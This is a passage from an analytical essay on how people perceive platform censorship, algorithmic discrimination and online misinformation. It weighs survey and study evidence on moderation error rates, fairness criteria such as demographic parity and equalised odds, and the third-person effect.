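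A related worry, that social media companies have too much power and influence in politics, has since declined. *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much* (St. Aubin, 2026) reports that 69 per cent of adults held this view in June 2026, down from 78 per cent in 2024. Republicans and Democrats largely agree on this, according to *Most Americans say social media companies have too much political power* (2026). These figures don't show whether belief in political censorship also declined, because people can fear a company's power over elections without thinking that it deletes opinions.

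### When unequal removals are evidence of bias

Suppose a platform removes three times as many posts by one group as by another. Whether this shows bias depends on how often each group breaks the rules. For any group,

share of posts removed = v × c + (1 − v) × e

where v is the share of its posts that break the rules, c is the share of those that the platform catches, and e is the share of its permitted posts that the platform removes by mistake. A platform that enforces its rules evenly has the same c and the same e for everyone. Three invented groups show how little the total reveals:

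| Group | Posts that break the rules (v) | Violations caught (c) | Permitted posts removed (e) | All posts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 80% | 1% | 8.9% |
| B | 2.5% | 80% | 1% | 3.0% |
| C | 2.5% | 80% | 6% | 7.9% |

Group A loses three times as many posts as group B when the platform enforces its rules evenly. Group C loses almost as many as group A, but mostly because the platform removes posts that follow the rules. Members of both A and C would notice that they lose more posts than B, and might call it censorship.

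Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues published a 2024 study of politically active Twitter users around the 2020 American election. Twitter suspended Trump supporters more often than Biden supporters, but Trump supporters also shared many more links to low-quality news sites. This was true even when the researchers used quality ratings from groups of only Republican laypeople, which answers the objection that the ratings reflected liberal fact-checkers' bias. A politically neutral rule against misinformation would therefore have led Twitter to suspend more Trump supporters than Biden supporters.

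This shows that bias can't be inferred from unequal suspensions alone, but it doesn't show that Twitter was unbiased. The researchers could see who had lost an account but not why Twitter had suspended it, so they couldn't rule out that the company enforced a neutral rule more strictly against one side. The study also doesn't settle whether platforms should have such a rule, which some conservatives dispute.

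Evidence about groups like C comes from a 2021 survey by Oliver Haimson and colleagues, which Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024) summarise in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*. Conservative, transgender and Black users all reported many removals. Conservatives had typically lost posts that broke rules on hate speech or misinformation, while Black and transgender users had often lost posts about their own experiences that complied with the rules. If these accounts are accurate, the platforms' error rates differed by group, which both users and researchers would recognise as a form of bias.

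The survey relied on users' reports about their own posts, and people aren't neutral judges of whether they broke a rule. Only the platforms could measure wrongful removals across all cases, by having reviewers who don't know the author's identity reassess a random sample of removed posts from each group. To estimate e properly, the platforms would also need to know how many permitted posts each group had published.

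### TikTok users with marginalised identities

Ungless and colleagues looked for similar differences on TikTok. They surveyed 627 people in the UK who had posted there, recruited through Prolific in 2023 and 2024. They defined censorship as the removal or suppression of posts. Of the respondents, 12.8 per cent reported having a post removed and 14.1 per cent reported having one suppressed.

The pattern by identity is less tidy than the paper's conclusion, which is that marginalised creators are more likely to lose posts that people generally regard as within the rules. The researchers give the coefficients of a statistical model that predicts who reports a removal. For respondents without a disability, these imply the following chances:

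| | Straight | Not straight |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 15% | 4% |
| Women and nonbinary people | 8% | 17% |

Straight men had posts removed at almost the same rate as women and nonbinary people who are not straight, and at a much higher rate than gay and bisexual men. Some of these groups are small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the results show no general pattern of marginalised users losing more posts. Men were more likely than women to say they had posted offensive material, which accounted for their higher rate of removals for offensiveness. This resembles Haimson's result for conservatives.

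Disability has the clearest effect. Disabled respondents' odds of reporting a removal were about 2.3 times those of other respondents, and their odds of reporting suppression were about 2.7 times as high. Disabled users posted more on controversial topics, but the difference remained after the researchers allowed for that. The survey included only 73 disabled respondents, but leaked documents make their suspicions much easier to believe. In 2019 the German news site Netzpolitik published internal TikTok documents showing that moderators had deliberately limited the reach of videos featuring disabled people.

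The figures for ethnicity are weaker. Black respondents reported suppression more often than white respondents, at 20 per cent (nine people out of 45) against 12.5 per cent, but a gap of that size could easily be chance. The survey also told respondents that a video with very few views might be an example of suppression, so the count probably includes videos that were just unpopular. Around a third of the people who chose "other" as the type of post TikTok had suppressed weren't sure of the reason.

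Beliefs did not closely follow personal experience either. Nonbinary respondents agreed more strongly than men that TikTok's algorithm censors posts about social justice, though none of them reported having such a post removed. They may have heard about such censorship from other creators. Six straight respondents reported having offensive posts removed but said they had never posted anything offensive, presumably because they disagreed with TikTok about what counts as offensive.

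Ungless and colleagues acknowledge that the word "censorship" may have affected the answers and suggest that future surveys ask only about "removal" and "suppression". They also caution against concluding that a group suffers no harm just because their survey did not find any. One of the few respondents who had left TikTok gave excessive moderation as a reason, but a sample made up largely of current users can't show how many people leave because of censorship.

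### "Censoring" and "restricting"

Americans dislike censorship in general and support a good deal of it in particular. Surveys from 2025 produced these results:

| Statement | Agree |
|---|---|
| It is important that people can use the internet without censorship | 91% |
| Technology companies should restrict false information online | 60% |
| The government should restrict false information online, even if this limits freedom of information | 51% |
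| Online speech should be uncensored | 48% |

ThePrint reports the first figure, from a Pew survey. MediaPost's *Support For Online Content Restrictions Slips Among Americans, Pew Finds* reports the second and third, from another Pew survey, of 5,123 adults. Goldberg reports the last, from the polling company YouGov. If both Pew surveys describe the same population, at least 42 per cent of adults (91 + 51 − 100) value an internet without censorship and also want the government to restrict falsehoods on it. Some of them may be inconsistent, but others probably don't consider removing a lie to be censorship.

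Support for restrictions has slipped a little since 2023, when 55 per cent wanted the government to act against false information and 65 per cent wanted companies to. Pew's question used the word "restrict", whereas Brown's article in *Reason* magazine is headlined *Fewer People Support Censoring False Information Online* and Calvert's title refers to "federal censorship". The word is defensible, since a government that suppresses false statements is censoring in the strict legal sense. But people who read only the headlines would not learn that about half of Americans had just supported the policy. Support might well have been lower if Pew had asked about "censorship".

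In the YouGov survey, 65 per cent agreed that free speech does not oblige companies to "amplify or widely distribute every person's views". Goldberg concludes that most Americans reject a duty to *host* all speech, but hosting and amplifying are different things. At least 13 per cent must have agreed with both the amplification statement and the one about uncensored speech. Those views can be consistent, because a platform can leave every post up without promoting any of them. The nurse could agree too, since she wants the platform only to stop halving her video's score, not to amplify it.

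The parties have moved closer on both questions. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of Republicans who wanted uncensored online speech fell from 67 to 57 per cent, while among Democrats it rose from 31 to 41 per cent.

A survey question can also make people choose between two dangers when they are very worried about both. In April 2026 the Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether they worried more about disinformation or about the federal government deciding what is allowed. Among Republicans, 52% chose the government and 45% chose disinformation, a gap small enough to be chance in a subgroup of that poll.

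Support for removal is stronger when people are asked about a specific harm. In a 2025 survey across several countries, led by researchers from Oxford and Munich, most people wanted platforms to remove posts that threaten or incite violence. Few people would call that censorship. Asking only about "content moderation" would not show how much people's opinions depend on the post.

### The Federal Trade Commission's question

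In February 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, asked the public for comments on "tech censorship". It wanted to hear from people platforms had banned, shadowbanned or otherwise penalised for what they said or whom they associated with.

The inquiry's name determines in advance how submissions are classified. The nurse's story would count as censorship whether the platform had followed its rules, misapplied them or done nothing. A user who thinks platforms leave up too many threats would have no obvious reason to reply. Only a minority of respondents mentioned censorship in the EU's 2020 consultation, which did not prompt them to do so.

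For an investigator, though, a one-sided call for comments can be reasonable. An agency investigating whether companies have misled their customers needs to hear from people with complaints, and they don't have to be a representative sample. If a company tells users that it never hides their posts and then hides them, it may have deceived them. Such deception is within the Commission's remit, even though the First Amendment does not bind the company. But it would be a mistake to cite the number of comments as a measure of public opinion.

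### Two errors of one filter

Experts' lists of harms mostly focus on harmful content that platforms leave up. When experts do include censorship, they often call it "overblocking" or "over-moderation", terms that suggest too much of something useful.

Not all researchers share that emphasis. In *Dialing it Back*, Kojah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call shadowbanning an "insidious social media censorship technique" that damages creators' earnings, mental health and communication. Like Ungless and colleagues, they apply the word "censorship" to private companies, as users do. Researchers therefore disagree with one another, as well as with the public, about what the word means.

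Both failures can come from the same setting. If the staff of the nurse's platform raised the threshold for demotion from 0.70 to 0.75, her video would keep its audience, but so would some videos that break the rules. A researcher who counts only harmful posts left up will see the change as a loss, while one who reads complaints about wrongful bans, like those on Reddit, may see it as a gain. To choose a threshold, staff need to count both kinds of error and judge how many lost health videos are as bad as one piece of pornography in a child's feed. A better classifier would reduce both kinds of error, but someone would still have to choose the threshold.

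One proposal is to let each user choose what to filter. *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of 983 American internet users in which 52.4 per cent preferred a personal setting to platform-wide moderation for hate speech. The margin of error is about three points, so the true share may be below half. Many of the 24 users interviewed for the paper were reluctant to set strict filters because they feared missing relevant posts or wanted to hear other people out. A personal filter hides a post only from the person who set it, so only some of the nurse's followers would stop seeing her posts. She still wouldn't know which followers had filtered her out, and their filters could misclassify her video as the platform's did.

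## Discrimination: unfair treatment as users describe it and as researchers define it

The nurse might well call the filter that demoted her video biased. She could mean that it works against her opinions, that it treats videos about women's bodies worse than videos about men's, or that it mistook a medical video for pornography. People use "bias" for all three, but fairness researchers usually mean the second, unequal treatment of groups. These different meanings make counts of concern harder to interpret. The EU consultation's figure for discrimination included complaints about political slant, and Verasight's respondents could rate "bias" without saying which kind they meant.

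### Equal selection and equal errors

*I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 109 fairness measures that researchers have proposed. Two of the best known show why these measures conflict. Demographic parity requires software to select the same share of each group. Equalised odds requires it to make errors at the same rates in each group, so it must select the same share of qualified people from each group, and likewise the same share of unqualified people.

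Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. Local employers have long trained mostly men, so 50 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. Two programs choose whom to interview:

| | Program 1, men | Program 1, women | Program 2, men | Program 2, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 5 of 50 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 27 of 80 (34%) |
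| All applicants selected | 45% | 24% | 45% | 45% |

Program 1 meets equalised odds but fails demographic parity, and program 2 does the reverse. Better programming would not remove the conflict. The share selected follows the same formula as the share of posts a platform removes, with qualified people in place of posts that break the rules. If q is the share of a group that qualifies, and the program selects the same share t of qualified people and the same share f of unqualified people in both groups, the gap between the shares selected is

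(q for men − q for women) × (t − f) = 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21

This gap disappears only if the groups are equally qualified or if t equals f. When t equals f, the program picks qualified people no more often than a lottery would.

Each criterion has an obvious weakness. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, objects that software can satisfy demographic parity by arbitrarily selecting unqualified members of a minority, as program 2 does with 27 of the women. Equalised odds treats the label "qualified" as given, so any unfairness that produced the label carries over into the decisions. The label may also be wrong. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) discusses data on COMPAS, software that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. In those data, police had rearrested 21 per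 cent of Black defendants and 12 per cent of white ones. Error rates calculated from arrests can't show how much of that gap comes from differences in offending and how much from differences in policing.

### Which criterion people choose

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, tried to find out which fairness criterion ordinary people apply. They recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to judge predictions of crime. They also gathered another 100 sets of answers on skin cancer predictions. In each test, a participant saw ten imaginary people, colour-coded by race and sex, with each person's true outcome and two algorithms' predictions. The algorithms were equally accurate overall, and the participant had to say which was more discriminatory.

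Participants took at most 20 tests from a pool of 9,262. After each answer, software updated the probability that the person was following each of four criteria, then chose the next test that would best distinguish among the criteria. These were demographic parity, equal accuracy, equal false negative rates (the share of true cases missed) and equal false discovery rates (the share of positive predictions that are wrong).

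Demographic parity matched the choices of 80 per cent of participants with high probability in the crime scenario and 73 per cent in the cancer scenario. No other criterion matched more than 4 per cent. The researchers had predicted that people would look for equal error rates in the crime scenario and equal accuracy in the cancer scenario. One typical explanation for a choice was "It expected only black females to reoffend."

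Participants could see a pattern like that from the predictions alone, but for the other criteria they had to check each prediction against the truth. To test whether this effort affected the results, Srivastava and colleagues gave 20 people per scenario a version that did the calculations for them. Demographic parity still matched the choices of 17 of the 20 participants in the crime scenario, but only nine in the cancer scenario. The paper calls both results a majority, but nine is less than half of 20. The experiment also can't show that people prefer demographic parity to equalised odds, because equalised odds was not among the four criteria tested.

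Luo and colleagues used a different method and got nearly the opposite answer. They asked people without AI expertise to assess software that rates borrowers as good or bad credit risks. A researcher guided each person through choosing which characteristics to check and which measure of fairness to apply to each. Of the 128 choices that 26 people made, 31 were for counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's result stay the same if only one characteristic changes. Ten were for equalised odds and none for demographic parity. *EARN Fairness* also reports that none of its 18 lay participants put demographic parity first, and that they reached no consensus on any other measure.

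People in the credit study also objected to more than researchers usually check. Luo and colleagues note that experts who use the same data often examine only age, sex and whether someone is a foreign worker. Participants chose six characteristics on average, and 15 of the 26 wanted to check whether the software treated people differently for not giving a telephone number. One called this "just nonsense". The law doesn't protect people without telephones as a group, but a refused borrower may reasonably find the reason arbitrary. These counts leave out four people who judged fairness mainly by whether an applicant could afford the loan.

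These findings can be reconciled, because someone can treat unequal results as grounds for suspicion without thinking that fairness always requires equal results. Srivastava's participants had to spot discrimination from a small set of predictions, where unequal results are a natural warning sign. Luo's participants had time to decide what a bank owes its customers, and could choose measures that compare individuals, which Srivastava had not offered.

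Tong and colleagues found similar evidence in an experiment that asked 85 people about software that detects cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was right 88 per cent of the time, and one trained only on Race B was right 78 per cent of the time. Participants then rated the fairness of a combined system that was right 88 per cent of the time for both races, 83 per cent for both, or 88 per cent for Race A and 78 per cent for Race B. They preferred equal accuracy when the separate models did equally well or when they had no information about those models. When the separate models differed, participants tended to judge the system that kept the difference as fairer, even though 88 per cent for both races would have left nobody worse off. Perhaps they doubted that 88 per cent for both was achievable.

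The participants were hardly typical members of the public, since Tong and colleagues recruited them through LinkedIn groups for data scientists, graduate dormitories and an engineering department's mailing lists. Tong and colleagues also report a key result inconsistently. In the abstract, they write that participants accepted a difference more readily when it matched an imbalance in the training data, but in the introduction they write that participants accepted it less readily when they blamed imbalanced data.

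A criterion would not be right just because a clear majority favoured it. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) argues that such surveys rely on an unstated assumption that people are good judges of what is fair. Tong and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rated algorithms as fairer when the decisions favoured them. A survey can still show whether people will regard a system as legitimate, which matters to anyone who has to run the system.

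### What people object to

*A Qualitative Exploration of Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, by Woodruff, Fox and colleagues, describes five workshops held in the summer of 2016 with 44 people from the San Francisco Bay Area who were Black, Hispanic or on low incomes. The researchers chose the word "discrimination" because, in their experience, people may take "fairness" to mean equality rather than justice. Each workshop lasted five hours and covered three scenarios: a news site that shows high-paying jobs to a man and low-wage ones to a woman, search suggestions that portray Black men and children as criminals, and a restaurant map that leaves out neighbourhoods with high crime.

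Most participants had never heard of algorithmic discrimination, but they knew discrimination well from shops, employers and the police, and reacted strongly. Stereotypes on screen upset them most, especially ones their children might see. They were much less troubled by small statistical gaps, which researchers worry about because the effects add up over many decisions. One participant said, "I don't expect perfection, of course." They often blamed programmers, whom they pictured as privileged white men, or a prejudiced society, and rarely mentioned unrepresentative training data.

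They also disliked personalisation based on other people with similar characteristics. "They're just basing it on what they think I am," one participant complained. Her complaint combines two meanings of "bias". The guess is unfair because it relies on a group, and inaccurate because she differs from that group. The workshops were held at Google and Google researchers helped organise them, which might have softened criticism, although Woodruff and colleagues still recorded plenty.

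Two years later, the Pew Research Center described four automated systems to 4,594 American adults and asked them to explain in their own words why each was acceptable or not. Smith (2018), in *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms*, reports the results. The objections below are shares of those who found a system unacceptable:

| System | Found it acceptable | Most common objection | Objection closest to discrimination |
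|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance score based on many kinds of behaviour | 31% | It violates privacy (26%) | Potentially unfair or discriminatory (15%) |
| Risk score for people up for parole | 42% | Every person or situation is different (26%) | Unfair bias or profiling (9%) |
| Analysis of videos of job interviews | 32% | It is flawed or won't work (about 20%) | Not fair to the people evaluated (14%) |
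| Screening of CVs | 41% | It removes the human element (36%) | Not fair, or may miss the best person (23%) |

Only the parole category is clearly about bias. The 9 per cent in that category are a share of the 56 per cent who found the system unacceptable, so they make up about 5 per cent of all adults. But a tenth of those who accepted the system, or 4 per cent of all adults, did so because they thought it would be fairer and less biased than the present one. Among people who raised bias unprompted, almost as many cited it in favour of the software as against it.

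Some other objections are also about fairness. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, distinguish fair outcomes, fair procedures and fair treatment of the person, such as giving her an adequate explanation. Formal criteria mostly cover outcomes. A person who wants a human to read her CV is objecting to the procedure, and would still object if the program met every criterion in the previous tables. One woman objected to the parole score because "you're determining a person's future based on another person's choices". Pew categorises her objection separately from bias, but it is close to what the workshop participants disliked about personalisation.

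### What one person can't see

A woman whom program 1 rejects learns only that she didn't get an interview. To detect a difference between men and women, she would need other applicants' results, and quite a lot of them. For a four-in-five chance of distinguishing two selection rates, p₁ and p₂, from luck by the usual statistical standard, the number needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

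If 45 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women got interviews, applicants would need results for about 76 men and 76 women to detect the difference. If the rates were 10 and 8 per cent, they would need about 3,200 of each, even though women would still get a fifth fewer interviews than they would at the men's rate. Either comparison would show only that the program selected men and women at different rates. To learn whether it made more mistakes about women, the applicants would also need to know who was qualified.

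The nurse also cannot tell from one demoted video whether the filter regularly scores videos about breast cancer higher than equally medical ones about prostate cancer.

Better access to data doesn't always solve this, because people can miss a pattern in the data they are shown. Cheng Chen, S. Shyam Sundar and Eunchae Jang showed 769 people examples of the faces used to train a system that recognises emotions. In some versions, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad ones mostly Black. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, most participants noticed no bias. They generally suspected it only when the system made more mistakes about Black faces. In the experiment that recruited equal numbers of Black and white people, Black participants were more likely to notice bias, but often only when the sad faces were Black.

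Such patterns are even harder to notice in recommendations. Ahn, Wolter and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Counterfactual Exploration of Algorithmic Harms in Recommender Systems*, interviewed eight people who used recommendation services daily. None knew at first that these services can stereotype users, but all considered it serious once they knew. Five wanted to compare their recommendations with other people's, such as those of other women or of people with similar tastes. Eight interviews can't show how common these responses are, and people may call almost any harm serious after a researcher has explained it to them.

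### When people compare notes

If users seldom mention discrimination because individuals can't see it, people who can compare their treatment with others' should complain more. About half of the Reddit posts on bias and unfairness were by or about gig workers, which fits this prediction. Drivers see pay offers in an app many times a day and can compare them with other drivers' offers.

The largest comparison of this kind in Britain covers 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers. The drivers obtained their own records under data protection law, and researchers analysed the records with help from Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers get data about their work (University of Oxford, 2025). In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) found that after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, drivers' pay fell, became less predictable and varied more between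 drivers. They also found that Uber took a larger cut and drivers waited longer for jobs. Uber rejected the findings, according to the TaxiPoint headline *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025).

A driver could notice that his own pay was falling, but only the pooled records could show that inequality between drivers had grown. That inequality is not in itself discrimination in the researchers' sense, because the better-paid drivers need not differ from the rest in sex or race. To show discrimination, the records would also have to include those characteristics, and the 258 drivers who asked for their data may not be typical. The case supports part of the visibility explanation. Workers can discover unequal treatment by comparing records, but they may be angry mainly because it concerns their pay.

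Job applicants are less able to compare their treatment with that of others because they rarely know who else applied, and people who were rejected have more reason to post about it than people who were hired. A couple of the workshop participants described unfair decisions by computer systems about jobs or scholarships, but complaints about discriminatory hiring were rare on Reddit.

Researchers can get around this by varying one characteristic and keeping everything else the same, much as counterfactual fairness requires. Woodruff and colleagues describe an experiment on Airbnb in which requests from guests with distinctively African American names were 16 per cent less likely to succeed than identical requests from guests with distinctively white names. Hosts made those decisions, but the same method works on software. No single guest could make this comparison, but the public can still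 learn about such findings from the news, and several workshop participants had heard stories there about bias at Airbnb and other technology companies.

### Who worries, and whether a low rank means low concern

People's judgements differed by race, but the pattern depended on the algorithm. In Pew's 2018 survey, 61 per cent of Black adults thought the parole score would be unfair to the people it assessed, compared with 49 per cent of white and 38 per cent of Hispanic adults. White adults were the most sceptical of the finance score. Only 25 per cent of them thought it would be fair, compared with 45 per cent of Black and 47 per cent of Hispanic adults. Smith doesn't explain the reversal, but people whom ordinary credit scores serve badly may see more to gain from an alternative.

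Political differences in concern depend on which kind of bias people are asked about. In the Clearer Thinking survey, conservatives worried slightly less than others about discrimination but no less about ideological bias, a distinction that a single question about "bias" would have hidden. Srivastava and colleagues found no significant political difference in how people recognise discrimination. In their crime scenario, demographic parity matched the judgements of 80 per cent of liberals and 74 per cent of conservatives. But only about 19 of the 100 participants were conservative, too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

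Nearly all of this evidence is American or European. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a 2022 review which found that data on the perceived fairness of algorithms came almost exclusively from Western democracies. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) presents a survey designed for Bangladeshi students, with topics including ride-sharing apps and beauty filters. Categories drawn from American law and history may fit such settings poorly.

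Algorithmic discrimination is hard to see, which is a good explanation for why few people report experiencing it. This is less convincing as a reason why so few name it as a fear, because people readily name job losses that haven't happened to them. Pew's respondents were also aware that programs could be biased. Fifty-eight per cent said that computer programs will always reflect their designers' biases, but few gave bias as their reason for rejecting a particular system.

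Indifference to discrimination doesn't fit the evidence either, given the reactions in the workshops, the high ratings bias receives when it is on a list, and a later Pew survey in which the public and AI experts were about equally concerned about it. Many people probably object to discrimination, but object more immediately to being judged by software at all. To test this, a pollster could describe the CV program to everyone and tell a random half that it selects 45 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women. If many more people in that half then named discrimination, much of the reason for the low rankings would be that respondents couldn't see the difference in selection rates.

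## Misinformation and the belief that other people are the ones at risk

People bring up misinformation far more often than discrimination, though both are hard to detect in one's own case. Misinformation ranked at or near the top of every list that included it. But on Reddit, where people mostly described what had happened to them, hardly anyone complained about political disinformation.

Most people who report a concern about misinformation are probably worried about somebody else. Suppose one of the nurse's followers watches a video claiming that mammograms cause most breast cancers. If she believes it, she sees no reason to complain. If she realizes it is false, she may complain about what it could do to less careful viewers. She could tell a pollster that the video had misled her only if she had believed it and later learned it was false, and even then she might be too embarrassed to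 say so.

### Subtracting one answer from another

Psychologists call the tendency to think that media influence other people more than oneself the third-person effect. To measure it, they ask people to rate the same influence twice and subtract:

third-person effect = rated effect on others − rated effect on oneself

The Pew Research Center asked American teenagers such a pair of questions about social media in general. Faverio, Anderson and Park (2025), in *Teens, Social Media and Mental Health*, report the answers of 13- to 17-year-olds from a survey of 1,391 teenagers and their parents in autumn 2024:

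| Effect of social media | On people their age | On themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly negative | 48% | 14% |
| Neither positive nor negative | about 41% | 58% |
| Mostly positive | 11% | 28% |

Forty-eight per cent of teenagers saw a mostly negative effect on their peers, but only 14 per cent saw one on themselves. That gap of 34 percentage points is up from 23 in 2022, when the figures were 32 and 9 per cent. Even if everyone who saw a negative effect on themselves also saw one on their peers, at least 34 per cent of teenagers saw it only in their peers.

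These teenagers could be right about their peers even if everyone's answer about themselves is correct. In that case, social media on balance helps twice as many teenagers as it harms, but a teenager who thinks of a classmate with an eating disorder may reasonably decide that severe harm to a few outweighs mild benefits to many.

Teenagers' answers about themselves may also be too favourable, or at least leave out a good deal. In the same survey, 45 per cent said social media hurt the amount of sleep they got and 40 per cent said it hurt their productivity, but 74 per cent said it made them feel more connected to their friends. A teenager who sleeps badly but feels close to her friends can honestly answer "neither". The 14 per cent who think the harm outweighs the good therefore do not include everyone who has been harmed.

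Some gaps between personal and general answers need no psychological explanation. In Pew's next survey, described in *Teens' Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat* (Faverio, Park and Gottfried, 2026), about three quarters of teenage users of each platform saw harassment and bullying there as a problem for people their age. On Snapchat, 27 per cent had experienced at least one of three kinds of it themselves, as had just under a fifth on each of the other two platforms. If a quarter of the students at a school are harassed, the school has a problem, and students who haven't been harassed are right to call it one.

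### Confidence in oneself and doubts about strangers

Altay and Acerbi (2023), in *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible*, applied the method to misinformation. They asked 300 people in the UK and 302 in the US how dangerous misinformation was, then how far they agreed that they, their friends and family, and people in general could identify false news. On a scale from 1 to 7, the British participants gave themselves an average of 5.14, their friends and family 4.18 and people in general 3.47. Because these are ratings of ability rather than harm, the subtraction runs the other way:

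5.14 − (4.18 + 3.47) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.3

The American figure is about 1.4. Altogether, 77 per cent of participants thought people in general were more vulnerable to misinformation than they themselves were.

The more people believed that others were worse than they were at spotting misinformation, the more dangerous they considered it, with a correlation of 0.28 in the UK and 0.30 in the US. Altay and Acerbi tested four other factors, including a dislike of new technology and a belief that the world is dangerous, but these had weaker and less consistent links with worry. The result came mostly from participants' views of strangers. Those who doubted that people in general could spot falsehoods were more worried, while their opinion of their friends and family made no significant difference.

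These results don't establish the causal link implied by "because" in the paper's title. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation in worry, and alarming news coverage could make people both more worried and more doubtful of strangers. The survey also measured worry by asking about the threat to the country, to democracy and to society, which partly overlaps with asking whether other people are gullible.

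In a second pair of surveys, people who considered misinformation more dangerous were also more willing to like and share alarmist headlines about it. Altay and Acerbi measured only what people said they would do, but if people do act that way, those most worried about misinformation are spreading that worry to others.

People also overestimate how many others spread falsehoods. In a survey of 1,090 American adults, participants guessed on average that 47 per cent of Facebook users share false news stories, according to SciTechDaily's *Why Social Media Feels So Toxic Even When It Isn’t*. Earlier research put the figure at about 8.5 per cent.

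### Bad for me or bad for the world

The Neely Center at the University of Southern California regularly surveys American adults and asks about personal and social harm separately. It asks users of each platform whether, in the past 28 days, they have personally witnessed or experienced something that affected them negatively. It also asks whether they have seen content they would consider "bad for the world". In the first wave, with 1,965 respondents, 21.2 per cent of Twitter users reported a negative personal experience and 31.3 per cent reported seeing content they considered bad for the world, according to the center's *Social Media Index* (2023).

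A year later, the figures for all platforms together were even closer. *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months* reports that 27 per cent of adults had had a negative personal experience, and *What on social media is bad for the world?* reports that a third had seen something bad for the world. The gap is about 6 points, compared with 34 in Pew's survey of teenagers. The samples differ in age, but the difference in the questions probably matters more. Both of the Neely Center's questions ask what respondents saw in the past four weeks, so they don't have to guess about other people's lives. The personal question also counts a single bad experience, whereas Pew asked teenagers to judge the overall effect.

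The wording still steers people somewhat. Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years* prints the questions in full, and the one about the world gives "misleading, hateful, or unnecessarily divisive" content as examples, while the personal one gives no examples. When then asked what the bad content would do, 22.7 per cent of adults said it would misinform or mislead people, which was the most common answer. The post that reports this figure gives the same four percentages, in the same order, for the topics of the content, so one set is almost certainly a copying error. The error is probably in the topic figures, because the post puts local news first but then calls politics the most common topic.

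Misinformation came up again when people described how their own bad experiences had affected them. This time, they had recognised it and were annoyed or angry that it was there.

Content can also be bad for a person without being bad for the world. In the first wave, the neighbourhood network Nextdoor had the highest rate of negative personal experiences, at 26.1 per cent. Its users were upset mainly by reports of crimes near their homes, and those reports may have been true and useful.

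### How much false content people see

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case against the alarm about misinformation in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a review in *Nature*. They argue that the public debate is wrong about how much false and extreme content people see, how far algorithms are to blame, and whether social media causes wider problems such as political polarisation.

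The first argument is that misinformation can reach many people and still be a small share of what they see. Before the 2016 American election, posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook, a number newspapers widely repeated. The same posts made up 0.004 per cent of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Both figures can be right, because "reach" counts everyone who saw even one such post. Around the same election, untrustworthy websites received 5.9 per cent of Americans' visits to news sites. Americans estimate that 65 per cent of the news they see on social media is misinformation, though some may be counting slanted reports as well as false ones.

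Average exposure is also a poor guide to what the typical user sees. In one study that Budak and colleagues cite, 1 per cent of Twitter users accounted for 80 per cent of exposures to links from dubious websites. If 1,000 users saw 1,000 such links between them, the average would be one link per person, but ten users would see 80 links each and the other 990 would see about one link for every five people.

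This example changes how the third-person effect can be interpreted, because most people in it would be right to say that they see less misinformation than the average user. They would be wrong only if they assumed that the average user was typical and that nearly everyone around them saw a lot of it. The example is about seeing misinformation rather than believing it, so it doesn't show that 77 per cent of people can be less gullible than average. Altay and Acerbi do say that some of their confident participants are correct.

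Budak and colleagues argue that user demand matters more than algorithmic recommendations. On YouTube, only 0.4 per cent of recommendations led to videos from extremist channels, and many viewers reached them by subscribing or by following links from other sites. When researchers switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months, the users saw more content from untrustworthy sources than those who kept the ranked feed. Their political attitudes did not measurably change.

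Budak and colleagues want platforms to be held accountable for exposure among the small group that consumes most misinformation, where they think violence and other serious harm are most likely. They also warn that nearly all the evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe. Platforms invest less in moderation elsewhere. In 2020, only 13 per cent of the hours Facebook spent combating misleading content went to countries outside the US.

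### The replies

In the same issue of *Nature*, Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2024) argued the other side in a comment, *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*, and called the fight against misinformation urgent. The same seven researchers made their case at greater length that year in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (Ecker, Tay and colleagues, 2024). They reject the claims that misinformation is too rare to matter and that it does not change what people do.

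Ecker and colleagues argue that the claim that misinformation is rare depends on a narrow definition, and that with a reasonably inclusive one the amount is no longer negligible. Most of the studies behind the low figures count visits to websites listed as untrustworthy. If a respected newspaper runs an accurate story about a death after a vaccination under a headline that implies the vaccine was to blame, such a study records no misinformation, however many readers the headline misleads. Budak and colleagues accept that the studies they cite can miss false articles on trustworthy sites, but point out that counting whole sites can also exaggerate the amount, because much of what an untrustworthy site publishes is true. The wider definition covers more of what misleads people, but someone has to decide which headlines are misleading, and people who distrust fact-checkers will dispute those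 decisions.

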